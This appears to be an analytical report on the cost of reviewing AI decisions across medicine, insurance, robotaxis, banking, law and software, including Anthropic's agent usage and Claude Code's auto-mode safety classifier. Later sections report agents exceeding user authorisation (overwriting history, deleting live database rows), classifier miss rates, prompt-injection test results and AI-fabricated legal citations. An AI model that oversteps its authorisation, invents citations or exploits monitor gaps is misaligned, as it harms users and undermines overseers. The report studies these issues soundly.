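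In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo's staffing limits how often its cars can get help. If each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could give at most 3.5 answers per ride, or about one every three miles. The true number must be lower, since agents take breaks and wait for requests. This limit depends only on Waymo's own numbers and the assumed 30 seconds, though Waymo has an interest in making its cars look independent and Markey is a critic of the industry.

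Remote agents can also cause errors. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The companies had told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

Attention is a concern here too, and companies manage it differently. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, uses 12-hour shifts (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla told Markey that its remote staff typically do 7.5 hours of active work per shift. Waymo measures the correctness and speed of its agents' answers and checks a sample of them, which Day said Cigna did not do. Zoox takes robotaxis out of service if its remote staff become too busy, so a staff shortage reduces the number of rides it can sell.

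Staffing rules could greatly change the cost. According to a comment published by Human Progress, a project of the libertarian Cato Institute, China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule it has since loosened. Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty day and night to match that ratio across its whole fleet. At the same assumed pay, remote staff would cost $8.40 a ride, or 42% of the fare.

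### Banks and lenders

Banks use software to flag transactions that might involve money laundering, and an analyst decides whether to dismiss or investigate each alert. This section has no figures for review times or analyst pay for AI-assisted alerts. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry that staff will lose focus and miss the mistakes of models that are usually right.

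Older figures from American banks give an upper limit on the cost of reviewing an alert about possible money laundering. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks and so has a reason to make compliance look expensive, surveyed 19 of them in about 2017, before the current generation of AI. The banks had about 14,000 staff working to prevent money laundering, spent $2.4 billion on it and reviewed about 16 million alerts. If all of that money and staff time had gone on alerts, each one would have cost $150 and taken an hour and three-quarters, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. The true figures must be well below that, because the same budget also paid for software, checks on new customers and reports of large cash transactions.

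The same banks filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, equal to 4% of the alerts. Analysts therefore spend most of their time dismissing false alarms, which makes selective review attractive. If an AI system closes 900 of every 1,000 alerts, and analysts review the other 100 plus a random 5% of those it closed, they review 145 alerts instead of 1,000. They check the 45 random ones to find alerts the AI wrongly closed, because money launderers are unlikely to report those mistakes.

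All four figures are missing for lending. A lender learns that a loan was bad when the borrower stops paying, but it rarely learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid. A lender that judges its reviewers by defaults will therefore teach them to check approvals but not refusals.

### Court filings

AI systems that draft legal arguments sometimes cite cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief with six cases that ChatGPT had made up. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were fabricated.

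Measured checking times are missing, so this example assumes them for a brief with 20 citations and a lawyer who costs $300 an hour. Looking up whether each case exists might take a minute, or $100 for the whole brief. Reading the relevant passage to see whether it supports the argument might take five minutes per case, or $500 in total. Looking up the cases would have caught the invented ones in *Mata*, but it would have missed most of the problem in *Noland*, where only a few cases were nonexistent and the quotations attributed to real cases didn't appear in them. If the lawyer also spends two hours directing the AI and editing its draft, reading the passages accounts for 45% of the cost of the brief.

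A $5,000 fine is, on its own, a weak reason to spend $500 checking a brief. Even if the check catches every error, avoiding the fine is worth $500 only if an unchecked brief has at least a 10% chance of drawing one. For a $10,000 fine, the chance must be at least 5%. Lawyers also stand to lose clients, their reputation and their licence, so most have good reason to check anyway. A lawyer who doesn't may increase the total amount of checking, because the opposing lawyer and the judge's staff must then each search for cases that don't exist.

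### The sectors compared

In the table, R marks a reported figure, E an estimate calculated from reported figures, and A a figure that depends on an assumption about time, pay or price.

| Decision | Time per decision | Decisions per reviewer-hour | Reviewer cost per hour | Review cost per decision | Share of the service's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 2.8 minutes (R) | 21 (E) | $214 (E) | $10 (R) | 91% (A) |
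| AI-drafted clinical note | 2 minutes (A) | 30 (A) | $200 (A) | $6.67 (A) | 87% (A) |
| Advance approval of treatment | 4 minutes (R, disputed) | 15 (E) | $150 (A) | $10 (A) | Missing |
| Bulk refusal of claims, 2022 | 1.2 seconds (R, disputed) | 3,000 (E) | $150 (A) | $0.05 (A) | Missing |
| Driverless taxi ride | 106 seconds (E) | 34 (E) | $20 (A) | $0.59 (A) | 3% of the fare (A) |
| Money-laundering alert, 2017 | Under 105 minutes (E) | Over 0.6 (E) | Missing | Under $150 (E) | Missing |
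| Loan application | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Citation in a court filing | 5 minutes (A) | 12 (A) | $300 (A) | $25 (A) | 45% of the brief (A) |

The share for clinical notes assumes the AI costs $1, as the X-ray row does. Only the X-ray row uses measurements by independent researchers. Both insurance rows use Cigna's documents, the taxi row uses staffing figures from Waymo, and the figures for alerts come from a banking lobby group.

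### The EU's estimate

The closest thing to an official price for human oversight comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, which regulates "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants. The Commission estimated that organisations using such a system would spend about €5,000–8,000 a year on the time needed for human oversight. The supporting study, which the Brussels think tank CEPS helped to write, put the cost of all the main requirements at about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it, according to DataGuidance. SQ Magazine gives the total as €29,277, including €7,764 for human oversight.

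These numbers imply a system that costs about €170,000, with human oversight adding between 4% and 5% a year. At an assumed €32 an hour, €7,764 pays for 243 hours, or about 4,850 three-minute reviews. That is 19 per working day, which might be enough for an employer that screens a few thousand applicants a year. A lender whose staff spent three minutes on each of 100,000 applications would need 5,000 hours, which would cost €160,000. A flat annual sum is therefore a poor estimate of a cost that rises with the number of decisions, unless the law requires only light monitoring.

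The best-known criticism concerns a different cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025, and a small firm with one high-risk product up to €400,000. CEPS (2021) replied that the €400,000 figure comes from the price of a new quality management system, the formal procedures by which a company controls its products. CEPS had estimated that a system costs €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, so the top of the range plus a year's maintenance is about €401,000. It also pointed out that only providers of high-risk systems need one, and that firms that already have one avoid much of the cost.

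In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff defend leaving quality management out of their total, arguing that most companies that make AI already have such systems. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, replies that the debate depends on how many AI systems count as high risk. CEPS was defending its own work, and the Center was campaigning against the rules. Neither side tested the €7,764 figure for human oversight, which could be too low by a factor of twenty for a busy system.

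### Why the tax differs

The time reviewers spend on each decision varies far more between sectors than their hourly cost. Hourly costs in the table range from $20 to $300, a factor of about 15. Review times range from 1.2 seconds to five minutes, a factor of 250, even excluding the money-laundering alerts. The cost of oversight therefore depends mainly on how long reviewers spend examining each decision.

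Some of that variation comes from the work being reviewed. A radiologist takes as long to check the AI's reading as to read the image unaided. A remote agent spends 106 seconds on a ride for which the self-driving car travels an average of ten miles, including the miles it drives empty. At 15 miles an hour, a human driver would take 40 minutes, so the agent spends about 4% as much time. A lawyer can confirm that a case exists much faster than they can find a suitable one. The time needed to review software written by AI can fall anywhere in this range, depending on whether the reviewer has to reconstruct the program's logic or can simply run a test.

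Serious errors don't always lead to more human review. A driverless car can kill someone, yet its remote staff cost very little per ride. Collisions develop faster than a remote agent can respond, so the driving software has to avoid them by itself. The company therefore has to do most of its checking before the car goes on the road. This makes the cost of oversight more like the development tax that Leike described, which a company can spread over millions of rides.

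When an error takes longer to show, it matters who notices it. A lawyer's opponent has a strong incentive to look for fake citations and may find one within weeks. A patient may need seven months and two appeals to reverse a refusal, and most patients never appeal. A wrongly refused borrower may never learn of the mistake. In the last two cases, the firm has little to lose by checking less and is unlikely to find the error in its own records.

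Firms can also reduce the cost of oversight by moving review to countries with lower wages. Cigna shifted much of its nurses' work to the Philippines, and Day blamed the nurses there for many of the errors she found, though she was one reviewer in a dispute with her employer. Waymo employs about half of its remote agents in the Philippines but keeps the most complex tasks in the United States. Offshoring could in principle raise the share of errors that reviewers catch, if firms spend the savings on more time per decision.

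## Reviewer time in companies that run many AI agents

Cigna and Waymo decide how many cases each of their reviewers handles. Office workers who use AI agents usually have no set caseload, and they can start far more work than they have time to read. The most detailed record of the effects comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and uses them throughout its business. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that human attention now limits what the company's agents produce.

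The four researchers, who work at Anthropic, used personnel records, logs of agent sessions, calendars, Slack messages and interviewers' notes on job candidates, and they spoke to 17 employees. Park (2026), in the Korean-language *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, lists the definition behind each figure and notes that Anthropic released no raw data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic also sells the product it studied. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises a Guardian article in which outside researchers question the report's motives, at a time when a stock market listing was possible within weeks.

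A year earlier, people at the company still checked most of Claude's work. In an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work (Anthropic, 2025). Respondents preferred to delegate tasks whose results were easy to check. Some spent more time on a task with Claude than without it, generally because they had to debug and clean up its code.

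### Agents standing idle

By August 2026, Anthropic's agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, and 19 in the research teams, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). The count covers only sessions that employees directed. It includes the hours of subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task, so a single request can add several agent hours in one hour.

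Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) adds that the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for people and excluded waits of more than 30 minutes from the agents' hours. If employees work 50 hours, the ratio falls from 6 to 4.8. It falls further if shorter waits count as agent work, which the definition seems to allow.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. Waiting agents draw no wage and use almost no computing power, so they cost little while idle. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, objects that the researchers never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

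The 80% may also include a lot of time when reviewers were off work for the night or in meetings. An agent that works for three and three-quarter hours, stops at 6 p.m. and gets its answer at 9 the next morning has spent 80% of the time waiting, although nobody was slow to respond. Unless the researchers excluded such periods, they account for some of the waiting.

Agents can spend most of their time waiting even when no person is involved. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one night in which agents added 11 features to his phone app. Another Claude session managed them, and two AI reviewers checked each change. The model worked for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. The rest went to tests, builds, checks in a simulated phone and idle time. After a few changes, his next run produced twice as many features, so reducing the waiting can speed up the work.

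Idle agents can be harmless. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes and then needs five minutes of an employee's attention. An employee with three agents can answer each one as it stops, and gets through 12 pieces of work an hour. An employee with ten agents also gets through 12, because each piece still takes five minutes of the employee's time. Each agent now works for ten minutes in every 50 and waits 80% of the time. The company could switch off seven of the ten without losing any output.

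A long queue does harm if an urgent request sits behind trivial ones. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared the agents to children as upset about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. Employees have to sort such requests themselves, which also takes attention.

### Work that passes unread

The employee with ten agents can relieve the review bottleneck by checking each piece of work less closely. Cutting each check from five minutes to 67 seconds would let all ten agents run with almost no queue and raise output from 12 pieces an hour to 54.

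Suppose 2% of the pieces of work are wrong, as at the invented firm, and the shorter check catches 20% of errors instead of 60%. About one error gets through every ten hours at the slower pace, and nearly nine at the faster pace. If each missed error costs the firm $200 and other people $800, the extra errors cost society about $18 for each extra piece of work, and the firm bears $3.66 of that. If a piece is worth $10 to the firm and nothing to anyone else, the firm gains from hurrying even though society as a whole loses. The logs would show busier agents and higher output whether society gained or lost.

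Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long it would take employees to read everything their agents write. They converted each week's output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department. The last column is based on the assumption that an employee can spare ten hours a week for reading.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Share readable in ten hours |
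|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 2% |

For engineers, that is 6.4 million words a week, which would take about 427 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and a week has only 168. Nobody needs to read all of it, because it presumably includes commands, progress notes and discarded drafts, and a test can check a program without anyone reading it. But 250 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose, and comparing a contract with the terms a company agreed to takes much longer. Engineers therefore have to choose what to read, and the table doesn't measure how well they choose.

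Output per person is a better guide to how much attention each piece can get. Dominguez reports that contracts per legal employee reached 3.1 times their December 2025 level by 2026. A lawyer who used to handle ten contracts in a 40-hour week had four hours for each. At 31 contracts a week, the average is at most 77 minutes, including all work besides checking. This may be enough, since most of the four hours probably went on drafting, but the lawyer cannot have moved all of the old drafting time into review.

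The largest increase was in commits (saved changes to code) per engineer, which reached 5.1 times their December level. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase in May 2026, according to The State of AI. If an engineer spent five hours a week reviewing colleagues' changes in December, reviewing 5.1 times as many with the same care would take over 25 hours. Jarmak notes that review capacity in large organisations was already scarce before agents began writing code. So it's likely that changes have become smaller, automated checks have taken over some of the reading, or people look less closely at each change.

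The best evidence that quality hasn't suffered comes from comparing code that agents wrote for an engineer with code the same engineer wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed the two kinds of code about equally often. The comparison controls for many differences between people and projects, but not for which tasks engineers gave to agents. In the 2025 survey, engineers said they gave Claude work that was low-stakes or easy to check, which should have fewer problems than other work.

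Deletions and reversals also reflect only the faults that somebody noticed. If engineers read less of the code, they may find fewer of its faults within the study's 90-day window. If the rate stays the same while output grows, the total number of faults still rises. For example, if engineers reverse 2% of changes, 100 changes lead to two reversals and 510 changes to about ten.

Data on how long each code change waits for a reviewer, and on how many changes merge with no human review, would help show whether changes are queuing for review or going unread. The study's main measures include neither, and this report has no independent figures for 2025–2026. Long waits would suggest that engineers still insist on reading the code, while short waits, with five times as many changes, would suggest that they read less of it or that software does the checking. Anthropic could publish some of the relevant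 evidence itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how well it oversees its agents' actions and give outside evaluators the access to verify this.

### Time spent managing agents

Employees have responded to the large volume of agent output partly by building tools to manage it. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which includes writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing their work, and building dashboards to monitor them. Some employees have agents that sort other agents' requests or review their output. Dominguez reports that the number of written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year.

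Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the share of interactive sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10% to 22%. Bot Mutiny's summary describes this as 22% of employees' time, but the figure is a share of sessions. The researchers had a program classify 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, so a two-minute session could count as much as a two-hour one. In a 40-hour week, 22% would be almost nine hours, but the actual time spent on meta-work could be much higher or lower.

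Meta-work is also not the same as oversight. Writing a better instruction may prevent errors without anyone checking a result. The measure would miss the time an engineer spends reviewing a finished change outside a Claude session. To calculate the oversight tax, Anthropic would have to record the minutes people spend checking agents' work and divide them by the number of decisions.

Two other findings suggest that jobs are changing, though neither measures review. In an April 2026 survey, 20% of the answers to an open question described a move from doing the work to managing Claude. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of that increase comes from the company's growth, but meeting time still rose 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

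### What happened at other companies

Anthropic's employees have early access to its models and, in the words of one of them, face "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Their reading problem could be much worse than other people's. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), three of the same researchers therefore conducted 66 interviews at 58 American businesses that use Claude. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes the businesses as ranging from new AI companies to law firms, publishers and trucking companies. The researchers chose them for variety, so percentages of the 58 aren't estimates for the whole economy.

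*A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (发现明日产品的, 2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, reports that 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised a company's output, which would give reviewers more to read. Of the same uses, 19% cut a company's costs and only 7% directly benefited employees.

The same account describes the "Claude grenade", a long AI-written document that an enthusiastic user sends to colleagues to decipher, such as a seven-page set of instructions for an IT team. The sender may spend a few seconds on such a message and each reader more than ten minutes. If it goes to 30 people, together they lose at least five hours, none of which appears in the sender's productivity figures. This resembles external harm, except that it falls on other people in the same firm. The firm therefore bears all of the harm, although the person who decides whether to check the document first bears almost none.

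Some recipients refuse to read AI-generated work, such as an employee who told colleagues in a group chat that they wouldn't look at AI-written emails. That saves time, but any mistake in the emails then reaches whoever acts on them. At another company, the chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. In that case someone with enough knowledge happened to check, but the interviews can't show how often AI output goes without such a check.

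*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes another company, which cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it gave an agent the job of checking documents against its approval rules. Whether the company made oversight cheaper or just did less of it depends on what share of the violations the agent catches. Because the company never hired those reviewers, the cut would not appear in layoff counts.

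### Fewer junior hires

At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in mid-2026, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. In non-technical departments, they still made up about a quarter of hires. In April 2026, around a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI.

These are shares of a company that tripled in size in a year, while technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total. For every 100 employees the company had before, 61 were technical, including about 13 juniors. For every 100 it had then, it now has 300, of whom 168 are technical, including about 24 juniors. The dates behind these percentages don't match exactly, but the number of junior technical staff has probably risen by about 80%.

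So Anthropic isn't running out of trainees yet. It can also hire experienced people whom other firms trained, which an economy as a whole can't do. Testing the theory that automation cuts off the supply of capable reviewers therefore requires evidence from many employers. Of the 58 companies in the interviews, two-thirds were hiring less because of AI, though not only at junior level. Only two described someone losing a job because the company eliminated the position.

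The larger studies that Dominguez summarises fit this pattern. Researchers at Stanford found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below that of their peers in less exposed jobs. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger followed 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms and found junior employment falling behind at firms that adopted AI. In both studies the gap came mainly from reduced hiring. But in the second study it opened in early 2023, two years before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, so a shortage of people to read agents' output can't explain how it began.

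Having fewer juniors now could still worsen that shortage later, because judging AI output takes experience. McCrory, a researcher on both Anthropic studies, made this point in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), saying that Claude can assemble an overview of research in minutes but that the overview's value depends on the user's ability to evaluate it. One of the 58 companies thought it no longer needed junior analysts once its executives could use AI to query the databases themselves. Neely objects that juniors learn to spot doubtful results by writing such queries and having to justify them.

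Some law firms have juniors and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, so the juniors can develop judgement without writing the first draft. This makes review more expensive at first. If a senior lawyer costs $300 an hour and a junior $100, a half-hour review by both costs $200, instead of $150 for the senior lawyer alone. The extra $50 pays for training that the junior used to get while doing work the firm could bill to a client.

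## Evidence on replacing human checks with AI checks

Some companies whose AI agents produce more than their staff can read have handed part of the checking to other AI systems. An automated check lowers the cost of oversight without reducing protection only if it costs less than the human check it replaces and stops at least as much harm. Most measurements so far come from programming.

### How auto mode works

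In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, an AI model makes most of the approval decisions that users previously made. Auto mode became the starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August. By mid-November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system checks actions. Simple rules allow safe actions, such as searching files, which changes nothing, or editing files inside the project, which the user can review and undo. Most other actions, such as running a command or contacting a website, go to a fast filter, an AI model that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the same model examines it again, reasoning step by step before it decides.

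The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

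| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly stopped | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

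Auto mode would be hard to use without the slower stage. With a false alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions. The slower stage lowers the rate to 0.4%, so reaching the limit could take about 5,000. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, then over 10,000 actions the slower stage removes about 810 false alarms but lets through one more overreaching action. At ten seconds each, those false alarms would take 2¼ hours of a user's time, or $135 at $60 an hour. Many overreaching actions would do more damage than that, so a firm with a lot at stake might reasonably prefer the stricter filter without the slower stage.

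The saving over manual approval is far larger. Approving 10,000 actions by hand at ten seconds each takes about 28 hours. With auto mode, reviewing the roughly 40 false alarms at the same pace would take under seven minutes. It would often take even less time, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed without asking anyone.

OpenAI has a similar check for Codex, its programming agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or rejects any action that would reach outside Codex's sandbox, the isolated environment it normally works in. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the second agent approves around 99% of the actions it checks. That rate is weak evidence of the check's quality. Human users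 of Claude Code approved 97% of requests, and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe.

### Auto mode against human reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) directly compares human and AI checks. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

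The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Using both checks would have raised this only to 89.6%, because the testers stopped just six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If the two checks' mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder than average for people too.

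Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Fatigue probably explains part of the drop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start.

The table applies these results to 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous.

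| | A person approves each action | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 28 hours | 7 minutes |
| Cost of that time at $60 an hour | $1,667 | $7 |
| Dangerous actions stopped, out of ten | 1.4 | 8.3 to 8.9 |

The range in the last row comes from the miss rates of 17% in March and 11% in August. The table leaves out computing costs, which Anthropic describes as a small number of extra tokens per action. Manual approval in this example costs about $1,200 for each dangerous action it stops. This approval is close to nominal review, so a firm that replaces it gives up very little protection.

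The study doesn't compare auto mode with careful review. In the Microsoft experiment, people spent nearly four minutes judging each of an agent's answers and caught 54% of the wrong ones. Reviewing 10,000 actions at that pace would take over 600 hours, which few firms would pay for. A firm could still afford careful review of the few actions that matter most, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

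There are other reasons for caution. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. Rare errors are also easier to miss, although they are rare in ordinary use too. Anthropic reports no false alarm rate from the study, and a check that blocks a lot of harmless work can easily reach 89%. The March false alarm rate of 0.4% is reassuring, but it comes from an earlier version. Anthropic also sells the product and published the comparison to justify a change it was about to make. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these problems to explain entirely.

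Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade any harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The gap may not hold across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, perhaps because agents do more in them, serious harm would be equally common in both modes. Users also chose their mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

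The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Keen users of AI agents are presumably more likely to adopt auto mode and would produce more pull requests anyway. The figure also measures the number of changes, not their value.

Groups outside Anthropic have also run tests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed most unsafe actions when they deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. They warn against comparing this stress test with Anthropic's figures for ordinary work. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that worked with Anthropic, measured a miss rate of 12% on synthetic attacks, which fell to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

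Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran with no check, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that a check helps, because attacks succeeded 19% of the time without OpenAI's automated check and 5.8% with it. The software developer Simon Willison, who had predicted that such attacks would cause a disaster in 2026, writes on his blog that he would still like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results (Willison 2026).

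### What AI code review costs and catches

Auto mode has the narrow task of recognising dangerous commands. Finding bugs in finished software takes much longer and costs more. In Anthropic's Code Review service, a team of AI agents searches each pull request for bugs, verifies them and ranks them by severity. A review costs $15–25 on average and takes about 20 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Twenty minutes of review by a person paid $60 an hour would cost $20.

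After Anthropic began using the service, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though they could also ignore a wrong comment without marking it. Anthropic still leaves the approval of changes to people, so the service adds to the oversight tax unless it lets human reviewers spend less time.

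The most detailed measurements of price and catch rate come from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They traced 1,000 real bugs in open-source projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, and had AI agents review those changes without telling them a bug existed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and people found the rest later, after they had got past review.

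The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments 72% of the time. The best agent on Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 48% of the time. The Opus 5 agent found 64% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but it missed 20% of those they had caught. Yang and colleagues built the test with equal numbers of both kinds of bug, so the 50% catch rate they report for people alone results from that choice and isn't a measured human catch rate. They report 82% for people with the agent.

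In the table, the last column assumes that an engineer who costs $60 an hour spends two minutes on each comment.

| Reviewing model | Cost of AI review | Bugs caught | Comments per review | Engineer's time to read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $0.13 | 44% | 3.1 | $6.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.62 | 56% | 3.1 | $6.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.76 | 58% | 2.8 | $5.55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $2.97 | 72% | 6.3 | $12.54 |

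Even for the most expensive model, having an engineer read the comments costs about four times as much as producing them. The human part of the cost has shrunk, though, because reading six comments is quicker than reading a long change. If one pull request in ten contains a bug of this kind, moving from Luna to Opus 5 costs about $540 for each extra bug caught, of which roughly $390 is the engineer's time.

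Whether engineers save time is less certain. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which experts given AI-written reviews reported more minor problems, but didn't find a greater number of serious ones or save any time. They also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests in industry, which took longer to close on average with automated comments.

AI reviewers' performance also fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two private codebases at one large company. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the change itself, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, so a reviewer needed to know more about the surrounding system. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns the tool that ran the agents.

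Other tests give much lower catch rates. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026), AI tools found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. In *CR-Bench-v2* (November 2026), the strongest systems found about a third of known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The tests use different bugs, models and scoring, so a firm can't assume that any of these figures apply to its own code reviews. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the earlier version of *CR-Bench-v2*, also showed that agents designed to find every hidden issue raise many false alarms.

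*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, while the bugs that only a person would catch are becoming too few to justify that time. In a 40-hour week at $60 an hour, that time costs $240–360 per developer. The paper's claim that agents eliminate review delay is overstated, since Anthropic's service takes about 20 minutes and Opus 5 took about ten. For a developer who submits 20 changes a week, Anthropic's service would cost about $400, more than the human review in this example, while running Opus 5 as Yang and colleagues did would cost about $59. But as long as such an agent misses a fifth of the bugs that people catch, dropping human review means accepting those bugs, and the break-even rule still applies to that decision.

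### Whether checkers make the same mistakes

An AI model reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI. It is the same Codex model that generates code, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025). A model can sometimes recognise mistakes in its own code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers collected 89 AI-written programs with mathematically proven security flaws and asked the model that wrote each one to review it. The models recognised 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable. When writing the code, they had evidently failed to apply some of what they had learned about security. However, the 79% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models would also flag secure programs.

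Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee independent mistakes either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When a model graded a less accurate one, it scored it too high because it accepted wrong answers that it would have chosen too.

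Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to decide which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time. If their errors were independent, two of them would both be wrong on about six questions in a thousand. The actual figure was about 49, or 7.7 times as many. When one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 62% of the time, which supports the assumption by Catalini and colleagues that shared errors make AI checks less effective. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark accurate models wrong on the same questions.

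Smaller open models made different mistakes from these leading models, but they made many more. The averages that Hossain and colleagues report can be used to estimate what happens if a leading model answers 1,000 questions and gets 80 wrong, and a second model flags every answer it disagrees with.

| Second model | Wrong answers caught, out of 80 | Right answers stopped, out of 920 |
|---|---|---|
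| Another leading model | About 31 | About 31 |
| A small open model | About 44 | About 300 |

The weaker model catches more errors because its errors overlap less with those of the model it checks, but it raises about ten times as many false alarms. A firm would have to pay people to sort through them, so the weaker, cheaper model could easily carry the higher oversight tax.

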